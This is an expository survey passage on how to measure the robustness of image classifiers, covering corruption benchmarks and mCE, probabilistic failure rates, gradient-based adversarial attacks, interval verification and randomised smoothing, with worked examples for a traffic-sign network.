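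Such a network uses the upper bounds on the slopes to compute how much the runner-up could gain on the chosen class within the radius, and it abstains unless the chosen class leads by more than this amount. On a collection of handwritten digits, the network gave a correct and provably stable answer for 63 per cent of the pictures at an L2 radius of 1.58. For the remaining 37 per cent, it abstained or gave a wrong answer.

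*Beyond Robustness* (2021) points out that any classifier becomes globally robust if it keeps its labels where they are provably stable and abstains everywhere else. A network that always abstains also meets this definition, so the definition is of little use unless useful answers are also counted. *Playing it Safe* (2019) explains that refusing inputs near the decision boundary reduces errors under attack but increases errors on ordinary inputs, because the network rejects some that it would have labelled correctly. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that such a trade-off always exists for two classes.

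*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) gives a reason to let a classifier decline to answer. In its setting, robust classification is provably hard for a classifier that must always answer, but a simple rule that may decline is provably robust. The rule assigns the label of the nearest training example if that example is close enough, and otherwise answers "don't know".

The extra output is also unstable. An input just below 0.45 changes from "stop" to no answer after a tiny perturbation, so an attacker can still force refusals. Allowing the network to give no answer is a good option if the driver can take over in time, but a poor one if nobody is at the wheel.

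*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) leaves the network unchanged and restricts the guarantee to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. It looks for the lowest confidence level above which no permitted perturbation changes the label of any input. In the linear example, with the margin as the measure of confidence and a radius of 0.3, that level is 1.5 in L2 and 2.1 in L∞. Inputs classified with less confidence have no guarantee. If most real pictures fall below the level, the guarantee still holds but applies to few of them.

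The same paper allows a narrower claim, in which the designer rules out only changes to one particular class. For the car, a change from a confident "stop" to "yield" might be tolerable, but a change to "priority road" would not.

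## Noise and natural corruption of inputs

Corruption robustness is a network's performance on inputs altered in ways that nobody designed to cause errors. A car's camera, for example, often takes blurred, noisy or foggy pictures, but seldom the worst-case picture within an ε-ball. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) gives blur, rain, snow, brightness changes and faulty transmission as typical examples of corruption.

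Robustness to corruption is usually measured as an average. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines it as the probability of a correct label on a corrupted picture, averaged over the corruptions and weighted by how often each occurs. This definition is weaker than Freiesleben and Grote's formula, which requires the tolerance to hold at every setting.

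### Running a test

For the traffic-sign classifier, a test could go as follows:

1. Choose corruptions that the car is likely to meet, such as fog, motion blur and sensor noise.
2. Choose several severities of each, such as visibility of 400, 200 and 100 metres.
3. Apply every corruption at every severity to the same test pictures and keep their correct labels.
4. Measure the network's accuracy on the original pictures and on each corrupted set.
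5. Compare the results with a limit set in advance.

Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe much the same procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme. The programme's tools imitate particular faults. For example, they blur images to imitate camera vibration and remove pixels, columns or lines to imitate sensor failure.

The result depends heavily on which severities are tested. Light fog may not reveal any weakness in the model, while very dense fog can hide the sign, so that the image no longer contains enough information to determine the correct label. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest of five standard severities because it often obscures the object.

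The same method works for other kinds of data and sometimes doesn't need correct labels. In one ISO/IEC example, the tester swaps neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors and counts how often the program's output changes.

### Drop, ratio and corruption error

The two simplest measures compare accuracy on the original pictures, A_clean, with accuracy on the corrupted ones, A_corr:

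performance drop = A_clean − A_corr

accuracy ratio = A_corr / A_clean

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) uses the ratio, with A_corr averaged over all corruptions, to compare networks trained on real photographs with networks trained on computer-generated ones. Under one type of noise, the accuracy of a network with the common ResNet-50 design fell from 80.1 to 56.3 per cent when trained on real photographs, a ratio of 0.70. The same design trained on generated pictures fell from 42.9 to 5.1 per cent, a ratio of 0.12. The paper attributes the difference to some noise and blur that real photographs already contain and generated ones lack.

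Neither measure allows for the difficulty of the corruption. A drop of 20 points may be poor under a slight change of brightness and excellent under heavy noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. For corruption c, let E(s,c) be the network's error rate at severity s, which runs from 1 to 5. The corruption error is

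CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over all the corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100 per cent. The relative form subtracts each network's error on clean pictures first, so that it measures only the deterioration:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so it could mean subtracting the clean error once or at each severity level. Only subtracting it at each level fits the paper's results. The paper reports a relative score of 105 per cent for ResNet-50, whereas subtracting once would give roughly 80 per cent.

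Suppose the sign classifier and a reference network have these error rates, in per cent:

| Network | Clean | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Sum over fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign classifier | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 65 | 175 |
| Reference | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |

The classifier's corruption error for fog is 175/250, or 70 per cent. Subtracting each model's clean error five times leaves 150 for both, so the relative corruption error is 100 per cent. The classifier makes fewer mistakes in fog than the reference does, but fog lowers both models' accuracy by the same amount.

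Scores with the same name are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had prepared the corrupted pictures in slightly different ways, and it takes AlexNet's error rates from a later paper. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses a reference model other than AlexNet. It also defines "relative corruption error" differently, comparing a model's deterioration with how much the picture contributes to that model's answers.

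### When the measures disagree

Suppose noise lowers model A's accuracy from 80 to 64 per cent and model B's from 60 to 54.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Drop | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80 | 64 | 16 points | 0.80 |
| Model B | 60 | 54 | 6 points | 0.90 |

B is more robust by both the drop and the ratio, but A is more accurate under noise, with an error rate of 36 per cent against 46 per cent for B. A would score better on the mCE, which counts errors, while B would score better on the relative mCE.

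The drop and the ratio can also give opposite rankings of two models. A model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 75 per cent loses 15 points and keeps 83 per cent of its accuracy, while one that falls from 40 to 30 per cent loses 10 points and keeps 75 per cent. Poor models have an advantage on both measures because they have little accuracy to lose.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) discuss a similar pair of models and want to call the one with the smaller drop more robust. They argue that researchers should separate gains in robustness from gains in ordinary accuracy, and they propose a measure, effective robustness, that counts only accuracy under distribution shift beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts. This helps researchers test whether a training method improves robustness, but someone choosing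 a classifier for a car would still pick model A.

### ImageNet-C and its successors

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the mCE together with a benchmark, ImageNet-C. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 corruptions at five severities each:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
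- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

They added variation within a severity where possible, so each picture has its own fog. They discouraged training on the 15 corruptions, since the benchmark was meant to test networks on changes they had not seen, and supplied four further corruptions for use during development. Some of the early scores, in per cent, were:

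| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but its accuracy dropped slightly more between clean and corrupted pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs and that most of the progress came from better overall accuracy. The later designs made fewer errors on corrupted pictures and also lost less accuracy to the corruptions. DenseNet-121 made fewer errors than ResNet-50 on corrupted pictures despite making more on clean ones.

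The mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although the definition of robustness it is based on weights them by how often they occur. The weighting matters because a network's scores vary between corruptions. ResNet-50 made 57 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on images with changed brightness, but 89 per cent as many on images blurred as if by frosted glass. A car maker would care more about brightness, and would have to compute its own weighted average.

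A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures how often a network's label changes between adjacent frames of a slowly changing picture. When the size of the object changed gradually, the small network ResNet-18 switched labels between adjacent frames 15.6 per cent of the time, which comes to more than four switches over 30 steps.

Recent models do much better on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error score of 19.6 for its model, against 22.7 for Perception Encoder, 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. The ranking differs on clean images, where SigLIP 2 reached 89.1 per cent accuracy and DINOv3 88.4. These scores are less directly comparable with those from 2019, because the newer models use far more training data and larger images.

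The meaning of a good score also depends on the training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of 400 million web images and easily found ones that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. A model trained on such a collection has already seen noise and blur, so its score no longer measures how it copes with unfamiliar changes. This matters to anyone who wants to infer from a good ImageNet-C score that a network will handle corruptions the benchmark doesn't include, though not to a driver who only needs the network to work in fog.

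Li and colleagues built a replacement from six artificial distortions that rarely appear on the web, such as rebuilding pictures as mosaics of other pictures or covering them with unrelated image patches. One large model labelled 99.8 per cent of the undistorted pictures correctly, but only 45.2 per cent of the mosaics and 24.6 per cent of the patched pictures. After extra training on the distortions, it labelled 80.6 per cent of the mosaics and 67.4 per cent of the patched pictures correctly, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify many of the objects.

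The researchers also tested 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, so the comparison is with quick human recognition. The best models roughly matched the best human on three of the distortions and clearly beat the best human on the other three, though people remained ahead on the most severe version of one. Only a few years earlier, people had been far better than any model at recognising distorted pictures.

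Benchmarks increasingly test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* applies 49 corruptions. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest mCE on one set of questions, with 62.9 per cent of the reference model's errors, and InternVL3.5-14B had the lowest on a harder set, with 85.0 per cent. The ranking changed under the benchmark's relative measure.

The link between accuracy and robustness also seems weaker for these models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which the two were only weakly correlated. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites work in which moderate degradation of the input sometimes raised accuracy.

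### The chance that noise changes the answer

Benchmarks usually apply each corruption to a picture once. Probabilistic robustness concerns all the random perturbations that a single picture might undergo. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for a picture x with correct label y as

PR(x, γ) = E[ I( f(x + δ) = y ) ]

Here δ is a random perturbation no larger than the radius γ, f(x + δ) is the network's label for the perturbed picture, and I is 1 if that label is correct and 0 if not. E is the average over the random choice of δ. PR is therefore the probability of a correct label, and 1 − PR is the failure rate. If the network labels the original picture correctly, the failure rate is also the chance that a random perturbation changes the label.

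In the linear example from the previous section, the margin was 2 and the label was not stable within an L∞ radius of 0.3. If noise shifts each of the two values independently and uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3, the label changes only when both shifts are close to −0.3. This happens about once in 864 draws, so PR is about 99.9 per cent. An attacker would choose such shifts deliberately, so a high PR is little assurance of robustness to chosen perturbations.

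Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply the idea to the whole range of inputs. They require the network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from the distribution it is used on, where ε is the permitted probability of failure, not a radius.

A tester can estimate the failure rate by drawing perturbations and counting the failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that such a result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

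p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in n = 3,000 trials, the upper limit p on the failure rate is just under 0.1 per cent. At any higher rate, 3,000 trials without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Three failures would raise the upper limit to about 0.26 per cent.

The calculation treats the network as a black box, so it works for a network of any size. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also treat the network as a black box and give a high-probability bound on its mean squared error under noise. This bound suits networks that output numbers instead of labels.

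The scope of the bound depends on how the tester drew the trials. If all 3,000 are perturbations of one picture, the bound covers only that picture. If the tester perturbs each of 3,000 randomly chosen pictures once, it covers the average failure rate, and a few pictures may fail much more often. In either case, it holds only for the type of noise tested. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent can still mean many errors. A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the network could mislabel about 108 frames an hour and still be within the bound.

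### Failures too rare to sample

Lowering the radius in the linear example from 0.3 to 0.29 reduces the failure rate to about one in 9,000. A tester who draws 3,000 perturbations then has a 72 per cent chance of finding no failure. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million draws.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reach such rates by splitting one rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, uses the margin to tell how close each perturbation comes to changing the label:

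1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among them becomes a ceiling, and about a tenth of all perturbations fall below it.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise its margin above the ceiling.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the ceiling reaches zero, where the label changes.
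5. Multiply the fractions that survived each round.

If six rounds each keep a tenth of the copies, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With ten steps per copy, this takes around 60,000 runs of the network instead of 100 million. The method also produces perturbations that change the label, which a tester can check directly.

If no perturbation changes the label, the ceiling never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero. That result does not prove that there are no failures, because the small steps in the third stage can miss an isolated region of failures. ISO/IEC also warn that statistical methods of this kind, unlike some formal ones, give no guarantee.

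### Setting the threshold before the test

In the draft third part of their series, ISO/IEC require the assessor to fix a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. The assessor has to base it on the task, the intended domain, the use case and existing good practice. The draft contains no numbers, but it has a rule for each of three kinds of test:

| Kind of test | The system counts as robust if |
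| --- | --- |
| Performance on expected and unexpected conditions | The drop is below the threshold |
| A specific perturbation, such as added noise | The share of failed test cases is below the threshold |
| Estimated probability of a violation | The probability is below a critical value |

Developers should set the thresholds when they first plan the system. If they don't, they must set them during design, using a baseline measurement of performance. They must also test meaningful combinations of perturbations, such as fog at dusk. After deployment, they must apply the same thresholds to fresh data. For some more abstract measures, including one based on the curvature of the network's outputs, ISO/IEC recommend only comparing networks, without setting a pass mark.

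Fixing the limit first prevents a developer from choosing one that the network happens to meet, but the developer could still adjust the severity of the perturbation. Awadid and Robert's procedure allows a tester whose network narrowly fails to reduce the perturbation until the network passes. This is a sensible way to find out how much fog a network can tolerate, but the network has then met a weaker requirement than the original.

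The rule for failed test cases compares the measured failure rate with a threshold but ignores the number of trials. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent, a network with no failures in 100 trials passes, although its true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Comparing the threshold with this upper limit instead would account for the number of trials, and the tester would then need about 3,000 trials without a failure to pass a network.

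### Artificial and real fog

Adding fog to a picture by computer is cheap, but whether the result predicts performance in real fog is an empirical question.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial and real corruptions for networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They tested networks trained on the same clear-weather pictures, first on pictures with the 15 artificial corruptions at the middle severity, then on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that they lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

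| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing networks, though not for every condition. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though it looks different to a person. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and artificial frost predicted it better. A simulated corruption's name or appearance is therefore not a reliable sign of how well it predicts performance in real conditions.

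Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and reported that robustness to artificial changes at most weakly predicts robustness to natural ones. Most techniques that helped with artificial changes did not improve robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

The results conflict partly because the teams counted different images as natural. The photographs in the street study show weather and darkness, which some of the artificial corruptions imitate. Taori and colleagues used newly collected photographs, objects in unusual settings and neighbouring video frames, and there is little reason to expect training on noise to help a network recognise an object in an unusual setting. The street study's correlations are also not adjusted for accuracy on clean images, as Taori and colleagues' results are, so some of the agreement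 may only reflect that better networks do better on both tests.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that artificial blur predicts the effect of real blur, and shows that some sets of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) accordingly chooses corruptions separately for each application field.

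Even a high correlation between accuracy losses in artificial and real fog would not justify using a limit on the first as a limit on the second. If every network lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in artificial fog, the two losses would correlate perfectly, but a network that lost just under 3 points in artificial fog would lose nearly 6 in real fog. Artificial corruptions can help a developer choose between networks, but checking whether a network meets a limit on errors in fog requires photographs of real fog.

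## Adversarial attacks and worst-case accuracy

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, made to cause an error. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their e-mails to get past filters, and in 2014 researchers showed that changes a person would hardly notice could fool deep networks for images. Adversarial robustness is a network's performance when an attacker picks the worst change within stated limits. (Attackers can also tamper with the training data, which calls for other tests.)

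### Robust risk and robust accuracy

A loss, L, is a number that measures how wrong an output is. For a picture x with correct label y, an attacker who may add any change δ of size up to ε can raise the loss to its maximum over those changes. Robust risk is the average of that maximum:

robust risk = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over the pictures the network will be given, with their correct labels. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, robust risk is the share of pictures the network mislabels under at least one permitted change. Robust accuracy is 1 minus robust risk, which is the share of pictures the network labels correctly under every permitted change. Leaving the picture unchanged is permitted, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. As the radius grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

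Robust accuracy is an average over pictures, with each picture given its worst-case change. A robust accuracy of 75 per cent means an attacker can get a wrong label for a quarter of the pictures, including those the network gets wrong without any attack.

The order in which the maximum and the average are taken matters. Suppose a test has four pictures and the attacker has three permitted changes, each of which makes the network misclassify a different picture. Accuracy is 75 per cent under any one change, but robust accuracy is only 25 per cent, because the attacker can choose the change after seeing the picture. An attacker who has to print one sticker design for every sign in town can't do this. For that attacker, the risk is calculated by averaging over the pictures for each change and then taking the maximum, which gives the same or a lower value.

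### Why noise tests miss the worst case

Probabilistic robustness, the measure used for random noise, replaces the maximum in the formula with an average. A linear example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of 10,000 input values plus a constant, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. The margin at the current input is 1, and each input value may change by up to 0.01.

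The worst change lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each value then takes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 off the margin, and the contributions add up:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

This removes the whole margin, and anything slightly larger changes the label.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. The contributions are still 0.0001 in size, but about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The standard deviation of a sum of n independent contributions grows with the square root of n:

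√10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01

Removing the margin would take a deviation of 100 standard deviations, which happens only if all 10,000 tosses favour the attacker. The chance of that is about 1 in 10^3010.

Both changes have an L∞ size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 1, and differ only in direction. When the weights are equal in size, the worst change has √n times the effect of a typical random one. That factor is 100 here and about 55 for a picture with 3,072 values. A tester who tried 3,000 random changes would find no failure and could correctly conclude that fewer than one random change in a thousand alters the label. Someone who knows the weights could still alter it with a change of the same size. Real networks are not linear, but many behave roughly linearly over short distances, which is one common explanation for why tiny changes can fool them.

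### Searching for failures

Nobody can try every change in the ball, so testers search for bad ones. Most searches use the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. Where training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. The standard version, projected gradient descent, works like this:

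1. Start from the picture or from a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left the ball or the valid range of brightness, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2. If the label never changes, try again from another starting point.

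*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses 100 repetitions by default, with an L∞ radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. For pixel values from 0 to 1, 8/255 equals eight brightness levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. In the linear example, a single full-size step finds the worst change because the slopes are the same everywhere.

If a search finds a change that makes the network mislabel a picture, the network is not robust on that picture, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on the changed version. If the search finds nothing, the network may be robust on that picture, or the search may have missed a change that works. The share of pictures the network still labels correctly after the search is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between methods, with adversarial testing giving upper bounds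 and formal verification giving lower bounds.

### Searches that were too weak

An upper bound on worst-case accuracy can be far too high, and for years many published ones were. Suppose a network rounds its single input to the nearest tenth and answers "stop" if the result is at least 0.5. An input of 0.62 rounds to 0.6, and so does any input slightly above or below it. The slope there is therefore zero, and a gradient search has no direction to follow, so it ends where it began and finds no failure. But if the radius is 0.2, an attacker can change the input to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4 and changes the label. An attacker who tries a handful of values will find this failure, and so will one who leaves out the rounding when computing the slope.

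A defence can make the slopes useless to an attacker without removing the failures. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Many proposed defences turned out to work this way, often without their designers realising it. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause the same problem. No label changes, but on confidently labelled pictures the usual training loss gets so close to zero that the computer may round its slope to exactly zero.

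*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with showing that testing at one fixed radius can make a failed attack look like robustness. They recommended testing at several radii, which can expose a failed attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The network has to give that grey picture a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't be above 10 per cent. If a tester measures 40 per cent at this radius, the attack isn't working, and there is little reason to trust its results at smaller radii.

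Carlini and colleagues also published a checklist in 2019. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it includes adapting the attack to the defence, using a varied set of attacks, and checking that each attack has converged, meaning that more steps would no longer help. AutoAttack, a suite that Croce and Hein released in 2020, put part of this advice into a fixed program with nothing for the user to tune. It contains four attacks:

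- a gradient search that sets its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss;
- the same search with a loss that divides by a difference between scores, so that multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has no effect;
- a search for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels;
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if it survives all four. One of them, Square Attack, needs no gradients, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives this as a reason why masked gradients are unlikely to inflate the paper's results. When researchers ran AutoAttack on published defences, nearly all the defences proved less robust than the original papers had reported.

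Developers can still, even unintentionally, build a defence that stops only the four attacks in the fixed suite. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies how the defence works and writes an attack for it, as an attacker who knew about the rounding in the example above would. The result then depends on the tester's skill and is harder to compare across models. RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, uses AutoAttack so that results are comparable. It also invites adaptive evaluations from outsiders and restricts entry to keep out defences that only make gradient searches fail.

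Some direct evidence that weak searches miss counterexamples comes from an annual contest between programs that try either to prove a property of a network or to find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 60 test cases, some of which contain counterexamples that their designers deliberately hid from gradient searches. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that relies on projected gradient descent to find counterexamples, found none, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

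Those networks are artificial, and simple searches often do well on other networks. On 1,080 randomly chosen cases for small text classifiers, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples that exist. But when a search finds no counterexample, that result alone doesn't show whether the network is robust or is like the artificial ones.

The same contest's traffic-sign benchmark has 45 cases, which combine three networks trained on German signs, three pictures for each network, and five L∞ radii from 1 to 15 (presumably in steps of brightness). α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 cases, the runner-up in 22, and the program in third place overall in only one. No program proved robustness in any case. A tester who used only the third program and counted every case without a counterexample as robust would have reported 44 robust cases, when there are at most nine. These networks turn many of their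 internal values into +1 or −1, a step with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so masked gradients probably account for part of the difference.

### Proof by intervals

A program can also try to prove that no permitted change alters the label. The oldest and simplest method, interval propagation, replaces each input value with the range of values it may take, then computes the resulting range for each later value in the network. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0.

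Take a network with two inputs whose margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The current input is x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and each value may change by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Margin | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 |

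The margin is at least 0.2 whatever the attacker does, so this is a certificate, but the bound is loose. Both ReLU inputs are always positive, so the margin equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never below 0.4. The calculation gave 0.2 because it used x₁ = 0.5 in one unit and x₁ = 0.7 in the other, although x₁ must have the same value in both.

This looseness can defeat the proof. Suppose the margin is

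0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x from 0 to 0.2

The two ReLU terms always cancel, so the margin is always 0.1 and the label can't change. Interval propagation gives each term the range from 0 to 0.2 without accounting for the fact that they are equal. It therefore computes a margin between 0.1 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.3. Because this range includes negative numbers, the method can't certify the input, even though the network is robust there. The result is "unknown", which doesn't mean "not robust".

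One remedy is to split the range into quarters. If x runs only from 0 to 0.05, the lowest value is 0.1 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the other three quarters give the same bound. The bound is positive in all four, which completes the proof. But cutting each of 3,072 inputs into four would produce 4 to the power 3,072 pieces. Programs therefore usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off. Only the units that could be either need splitting, but even 20 of them allow about a million combinations.

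Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. A program that records ReLU(x) as x, which is correct for every x from 0 to 0.2, gets 0.1 + x − x = 0.1 without splitting. α,β-CROWN combines the two ideas by bounding every unit with linear functions of the inputs and splitting where the bounds are too loose. Leino and colleagues compute certificates by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input. These certificates take much less computation but are usually looser.

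Verification programs can have bugs, and most are designed for exact arithmetic, although real computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that for inputs extremely close to a boundary, even a counterexample may be valid on one machine and invalid on another. They hope eventually to require each program to output its proof in a form that others can check.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate by using random noise to build a new classifier from an existing one. Let f be any network that assigns labels. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the picture many times, uses f to label each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. The noise is Gaussian (bell-curve) with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every value in the picture.

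Suppose f labels a noisy copy of x "stop" with probability p, and p is above one half. Then g keeps the label "stop" for every change with an L2 size below

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. This simplified form of the result assumes that all the remaining probability, here 1 per cent, goes to a single other label. If several labels share it, the guaranteed radius can be larger.

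The formula comes from the worst case among all networks that label the noisy copies "stop" with probability p, which is the network that loses its "stop" majority after the smallest move of x. That network has a flat boundary between "stop" and another label. For a fraction p of the noisy copies to fall on the "stop" side, x must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the boundary. Moving x straight towards the boundary lowers this fraction, which reaches one half when x gets there. Any other network with the same p keeps its "stop" majority over at least the same distance.

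The certificate covers only g, so f may be as fragile as before on a picture without noise. A car that relies on the certificate therefore has to run the network on many noisy copies of each camera picture. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 is very heavy noise. Because f has to label such pictures correctly almost every time, developers normally train it on noisy pictures.

The probability p must also be estimated by sampling. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the label "stop", p is at least 99.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the radius is about 1.55 at the same confidence. Unlike an interval proof, this certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, but the method needs no access to the network's internals and works on networks of any size.

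The guarantee is also specific to the L2 norm. An L2 change of 1.16 spread evenly over 3,072 values shifts each value by about 0.021, or roughly five steps of brightness. An L∞ ball with a radius of 8/255 contains changes of L2 size up to 1.74, so a certificate of 1.16 doesn't cover the whole ball.

### Two bounds on one number

Search and proof are most useful together because they give an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 clean pictures correctly. A search finds successful attacks on 30 of the 95, so at most 65 are robust. A proof shows that at least 50 are robust. Robust accuracy is therefore between 50 and 65 per cent, and the status of the other 15 pictures is unknown. Reporting only 65 per cent would count all 15 as robust, and reporting only 50 per cent would count them all as failures. Both methods have to use the same network, pictures,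 norm and radius. With only 100 pictures, any estimate for pictures in general also has a sampling error of about five percentage points.

Ladner and colleagues report real figures of this kind for six networks trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes. All figures are percentages, and the upper end of the range in the last column is the sum of the proved and undecided percentages.

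| Pictures and L∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 |
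| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81 to 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35 to 32.36 |

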